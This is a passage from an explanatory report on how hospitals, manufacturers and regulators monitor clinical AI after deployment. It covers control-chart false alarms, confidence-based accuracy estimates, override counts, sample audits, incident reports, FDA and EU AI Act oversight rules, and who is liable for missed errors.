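Statisticians describe the false-alarm rate by the average number of measurements between false alarms. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) explains that researchers often set this number to 200 or 370 and then compare how quickly different charts detect a real change. If each site is measured monthly, a setting of 370 produces a false alarm about every 31 years at a single site and about every four months across 100 sites. The review warns that many newer AI-based methods may detect changes more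 slowly than traditional charts, and it recommends traditional charts when data are scarce.

*KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for unfair differences between patient groups, tested CUSUM charts on 16 diseases. It introduced an artificial change halfway through each of 48 runs and tried three alarm limits.

| Limit | Changes detected | Median delay (time windows) | False alarms | Time windows per false alarm |
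|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 41 of 48 | 0 | 59 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 1 | 27 | 21 |
| Strict | 38 of 48 | 2 | 11 | 52 |

With week-long windows, the loose limit would cause a false alarm about every ten weeks, and the strict limit about once a year. The loose limit missed seven changes and the strict limit only three more, so the strict limit seems the better choice here unless a delay of two windows could cause serious harm. The delays exclude missed changes, which makes every limit look faster than it was.

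### Combining data from several sites

Twelve sites of the same size would have a total of 72 cancers a month. If the fault affected all twelve, their total monthly detections would fall from 57.6 to 43.2. One month of data from all twelve would provide as much evidence as one site collects in a year.

Combining data is less useful when only one site has the fault. The twelve sites together would normally detect about 691 cancers a year, and that number typically varies by 26 through chance, so a loss of 14 would be harder to see in the total than at the site itself. A supplier therefore needs to monitor each site as well as the total. Hospitals may also be unwilling to share patient records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* simulated a federated service, in which hospitals can usually contribute to shared monitoring without handing over their records.

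Monitoring patient groups separately has a similar drawback, because a group with a tenth of a site's cancers takes ten times as long as the whole site to provide the same number of cases. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) still found that CUSUM charts could quickly detect a decline in groups for which the AI already performed poorly.

Large suppliers can spot a drop in detection sooner. In the earlier example, a supplier of Vara's size had about 1,500 cancers a month among its screenings. If detection fell from 80% to 60% everywhere, there would be about 300 fewer detections a month, while chance variation is only about 35. A few days of screening would be enough to show the decline once the biopsy results were in.

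Vara's certification for reporting mammograms without a radiologist depended on its monitoring system, ATMON. According to Vara, ATMON tracks changes in mammography equipment, system health, the software's operating setting at each site, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these signals move outside set limits, radiologists resume reading all mammograms at that site. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019.

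Returning the reading to radiologists protects women screened afterwards, but not those the software has already cleared. If the software at the example site cleared 500 mammograms a month and a fault went unnoticed for a year, radiologists would have 6,000 old mammograms to reread. Vara's account doesn't give the limits or ATMON's false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how quickly ATMON would detect a decline at one small site.

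### Estimating accuracy before outcomes are known

Developers can also estimate a system's accuracy from its own confidence. They first adjust the confidence using past cases with known answers. If the classifier is then well calibrated, its average confidence on this month's scans should match its accuracy on them.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a network's confidence separately for each diagnosis. Networks tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones, so a single adjustment can correct the overall average while leaving confidence wrong for both groups. MOVAL also combines several measures of confidence.

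Researchers tested MOVAL, which estimates a model's accuracy and sensitivity, on two sets of everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions, under 197 changed conditions. Most of these conditions were artificial distortions of the photographs, but seven used skin-lesion collections from other institutions. MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.8 points, compared with 19.4.

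A tool with an error of 16 points could easily miss the 20-point fall at the screening site. MOVAL might do better in screening, where there are only two possible answers. On one set of photographs with ten categories, its error for sensitivity was about 9 points. It also did well at predicting how closely automated outlines of the heart would match the reference outlines, with an average error of 3.4 points on a 100-point version of the Dice scale.

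These estimates are reliable only if confidence is related to accuracy in the same way as before. Li and colleagues expect this condition to hold best when only the scanner or imaging method changes, and less well when the patients or the definition of a disease change. Averaging confidence would have missed the errors of the surgical classifier that confidently mislabelled unfamiliar instruments. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of cases with known answers when a large change is likely.

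### When clinicians accept wrong results

Many hospitals can count overrides, the cases in which a clinician changes or rejects an automated result. A sudden rise in overrides may reveal a fault, but a steady rate doesn't show that the system is still accurate.

Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 results and clinicians override half of them. Later, it makes 60 errors in another 1,000 results, but the clinicians have come to trust it and override only a sixth of them. If they never override a correct result, the number of overrides stays at 10 while the number of accepted errors rises from 10 to 50.

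Clinicians' ratings can also miss errors, because a doctor who doesn't notice an error may approve the result. In PACS-AI, a doctor can rate any result, and a negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason. If approval falls below a set threshold, staff re-examine the model.

Clinicians' overrides can be a misleading sign of a system's errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined advice from GPT-4o at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged 115 of 1,469 responses potentially harmful. Clinicians fully or partly followed this advice in 67 cases (58%) and did not act on it in the other 48. In another 362 cases, they continued with a potentially harmful plan although the model had offered helpful advice. A count of ignored advice would therefore include far more good advice than bad.

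Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice than helpful advice, which they followed 22% of the time. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found many in which the model's advice supported a mistake the clinician had already made or failed to correct it. A clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually required a change of plan.

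### Checking a sample

A hospital can have someone check a random sample of results, including those that clinicians accepted, rather than rely on overrides. The Kenyan team drew its sample at random within age groups, from consultations in which the clinician had asked the model for full advice. Physicians recruited and trained for the study then reviewed the records.

Hallucinated content, which included clinically inaccurate statements as well as invented ones, appeared in 50 of the 1,469 responses (3.4%). The model read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

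Harm was harder to judge. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 responses that raised major safety concerns, so the result depended partly on who reviewed which cases. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients from the advice.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker kind of audit at the University of California, Davis. During a two-month pilot, 31 physicians used software that listened to consultations and drafted 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of these drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. Recording an assessment took a median of 38 seconds.

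| Problem | Drafts affected |
|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) |
| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if uncorrected | 19 (5.3%) |

If the other drafts had serious errors at the same rate, the whole pilot would have had about 400. The estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested. They may also have overlooked errors in notes about their own patients, although they had been in the room, which would have helped them spot invented statements.

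The software's supplier also measured how much the physicians edited 960 of the notes, and 14.9% had no edits. Those notes may have needed none, since physicians found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time, because a rise could mean that physicians are reading less carefully.

Sampling matters most when nobody reads the results. Hospitals often check radiologists' work by comparing reports that disagree, but when software reports alone, there is no second report to compare. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

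The sample has to be large if misses are rare. In the earlier example, an AI cleared 50,000 mammograms, 12 of which showed a missed cancer. A random sample of 2,500 (5%) would contain 0.6 missed cancers on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. If a fault raised the number of missed cancers to 120, the sample would contain about six. The audit could then reveal the fault, provided the radiologists recognised the cancers, but a smaller increase could easily go unnoticed.

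### Incident reports and recalls

Hospitals, manufacturers and patients can report suspected device errors to regulators. Some reports to the FDA concern AI-assisted surgical navigation, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the body. The system allegedly displayed an instrument in the wrong place, which could lead a surgeon to injure a patient.

Error reports sent to regulators can reveal a danger that no one thought to test for, but they don't give an error rate. Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports about a navigation system that surgeons have used in 10,000 operations. The error rate would be one in 500 if surgeons reported every error, but one in 50 if they reported only a tenth of them. Regulators often don't know the number of operations either. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that reporting rates for medical devices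 are typically low, and warns against relying on these reports to find errors.

A report also doesn't prove that the AI caused the error. The surgeon may have incorrectly aligned the scan with the patient's body, or a sensor may have moved. If reports increase after a manufacturer adds AI to a device, the AI may be making errors, but surgeons may also be using the device more often or reporting problems more readily.

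A recall is stronger evidence of a fault, because a manufacturer or regulator has decided the product needs correction. But unnoticed faults don't lead to recalls, so a product with no recalls may be either safe or poorly monitored.

Investigating individual misses can show what to fix. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes a programme that Thomas and colleagues (2023) studied, in which consultants gave a second reading and staff tracked patients who returned. The team looked for the causes of errors and compared versions of the software.

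### How often anyone keeps watching

Formal monitoring seems to be uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch. Some hospitals may monitor tools that lack one, though *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive.

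Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system. Yesil's article doesn't name the review or explain how its researchers chose the studies, so the quality of its method is unknown.

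The article's title also overstates the result, because a hospital may have oversight that a published study doesn't mention. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, the 95% upper bound means that up to 22% of all such studies could report a formal mechanism. The programme with second readings by consultants shows that some deployments have continuing oversight. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only 18 relevant studies among 628 records, and few of those 18 monitored a system in live use.

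## What do regulators require, and who is responsible for a missed error?

In the United States, the FDA can regulate medical software only if it counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. One condition is that clinicians can check the software's recommendations for themselves. The law therefore relies on human review for this software, but human reviewers missed many of the errors in the experiments described earlier.

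### Decision support outside device regulation

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The agency issued this non-binding guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. A program is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as laboratory analysers and heart monitors.
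2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA therefore still regulates software that reads scans or calculates a potassium level from an analyser's signal. It also regulates software that advises patients instead of professionals, such as the UpDoc insulin app.

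To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, list the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also point out gaps in the patient's data, such as a missing test result. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it.

The FDA has become more permissive about software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The table shows some of the FDA's examples.

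| Device rules not enforced | Device rules still apply |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
| Recommends a surgeon or conservative care for chronic back pain | Recommends care for back pain after a sudden injury |

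Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expects the updated guidance to allow many uses of language models in radiology. Lotter notes that a clinician may fail to catch a wrong recommendation. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn that many tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They want research on how much information to show clinicians and in what form. A list of diagnoses isn't necessarily safer than a single recommendation, since radiologists in Spitzer's study followed wrong diagnoses more often when they saw five options.

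Developers can meet the requirement for independent review mainly by providing information. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't generally ask them to measure how many errors clinicians catch. In Qazi's trial, wrong recommendations misled physicians even though the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and ordinary medical resources to check the recommendations.

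### Planned changes and monitoring

The FDA normally reviews one version of a device and expects it to stay largely the same, but AI developers often want to retrain their software. Since 2022, US law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

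For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners. The plan could specify the test images and the minimum sensitivity the new version must reach. The FDA would review this plan but not each new version, so a fault that the planned test couldn't detect might reach patients.

All device manufacturers must report adverse events and run a quality system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). But no general FDA rule requires them to measure their AI's accuracy once it is in use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency wrote that manufacturers "should have" a monitoring plan, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports, but "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation.

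The FDA has since asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Industry groups replied that existing controls are sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee these devices after launch.

### Human oversight in the EU and Britain

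The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and hospitals. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, interpret and override its results, and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, recommends that hospitals also set up a structured procedure for overriding results.

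The Act does not require a clinician to approve every medical result. A hospital could have someone supervise a system that issues some results on its own, such as Vara's, if that level of oversight suits the risk. The Act also does not set a minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date is August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products, including medical devices, and December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Medical software can count as a device on its own, so the 2028 date can apply to it too.

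AI devices must also comply with the EU's laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests. If one of those laws requires a notified body to assess a device, its AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and the manufacturer will have to comply with both that law and the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains that the amendments exempted machinery from this overlap but not medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

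Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, oversees medical software that counts as a device. Medical bodies have asked for stronger rules, according to Digital Health's *Clinicians must lead on AI in healthcare, say medical bodies*. MDDUS, a British medical defence organisation, says in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* that a doctor who signs a discharge summary drafted by AI is still accountable for it.

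### Is a clinician's review enough?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, May 2026) argues that relying on clinicians' review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and does not reliably protect patients. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid lump with ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's result, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If the doctor rejects it and the AI was right, treatment is delayed and the patient may sue.

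Reviewing the image again may not help, because the doctor has already examined the lump. It would be more useful to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with doctors, which a hospital or manufacturer could measure across many patients.

The FDA has authorised autonomous eye screening, so it is too broad to say, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues do, that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

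*Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, makes a similar case. It adds that constant review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have far more patients and less time. It also calls for more legal liability for the organisations that design and use these systems, and for community bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems.

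Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defended a lasting role for clinicians in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, though not in direct reply to the *BMJ* article. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their argument. Often no single treatment is correct, because patients have different goals and accept different risks. A doctor may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, and someone must answer for that decision. They believe that clinicians who will answer for the result weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

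This is a good reason to keep a named clinician in charge of treatment, but it doesn't show that the clinician will notice a wrong scan result. In the study Ashoo described, junior clinicians did not find more hallucinations when the stakes were higher. Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician truly owns a decision only while still reasoning about it, so approving results without thought is not enough.

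Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its results, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene (Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*). A hospital can check some of these directly, such as whether reviewers have enough time. If a doctor has one minute to approve a summary that takes eight minutes to check, the doctor's signature is weak evidence that the summary is right.

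According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), a scholar named Price wants hospitals, for now, to give reviewing clinicians limited, clearly defined tasks. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant review. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports on an analysis of 52 studies, in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. These results give some support for testing the AI alone as well as with a clinician.

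### Clinician, hospital or manufacturer

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, published a policy on AI. It holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm, even if nobody can explain exactly how the AI reached its recommendation. Ashoo was still citing this policy in October 2026. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published its own framework that month for dividing responsibility among the parties involved.

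A medical board's policy doesn't determine who must pay compensation. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates legal liability from professional accountability, and both from the duties of hospitals and regulators. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that a physician may be liable as the final decision-maker, a healthcare organisation for using an untested tool or failing to train staff, and a developer for a flawed system.

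*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that each party be responsible for what it can control. The last column below applies this idea to a hypothetical missed cancer.

| | Responsibilities | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Stating limitations, testing updates | Releases an update that misses small tumours |
| Hospital | Choosing and testing software, training staff, monitoring | Installs a new scanner without testing the software on it |
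| Clinician | Interpreting the result for this patient | Accepts a normal result despite an obvious lump |

More than one party can be at fault for the same error. A doctor can't normally inspect the training data or detect a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of patients, so holding only the doctor responsible would give the other parties less reason to prevent these problems.

A patient who sues for negligence in England and Wales must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard, and caused the harm. A missed cancer doesn't prove negligence by itself, since even two careful radiologists can miss one. The patient must also show that finding the cancer earlier would have improved the outcome.

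Product liability can be easier to establish because the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The law may treat AI inside a physical product differently, and the Law Commission plans to review the rules. European lawmakers are changing their product liability law to cover AI.

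Phillips thinks a court hearing a negligence case could blame both a hospital that used AI irresponsibly and a manufacturer that made inaccurate claims about it. But there is no body of English case law on negligence involving medical AI, so neither doctors nor manufacturers know what standard a court will apply. Courts consider guidance from professional bodies, so this guidance could influence how much checking they expect from a reasonable doctor.

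Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims, warns that doctors could face a claim whether they follow a wrong AI recommendation or reject a right one. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* describes how a doctor may do little more than quickly check the AI's advice yet take the legal blame for the outcome.

### Blame from the public

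Hospitals may also lose the public's trust, whatever a court decides. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* describes two experiments by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026). In one, people held a hospital more responsible for harm to a patient, and were more likely to consider legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

The other experiment compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together: the AI did the main task under limited oversight, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's result, or the doctor combined the AI's advice with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor made an independent assessment, but nominal review did little to reduce blame.

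The experiments measured people's reactions, not how many errors each arrangement would prevent. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, doctors and students who made their own judgement first did no better when the AI failed than those who did not. A hospital could therefore adopt the arrangement the public prefers and still miss as many errors as before.
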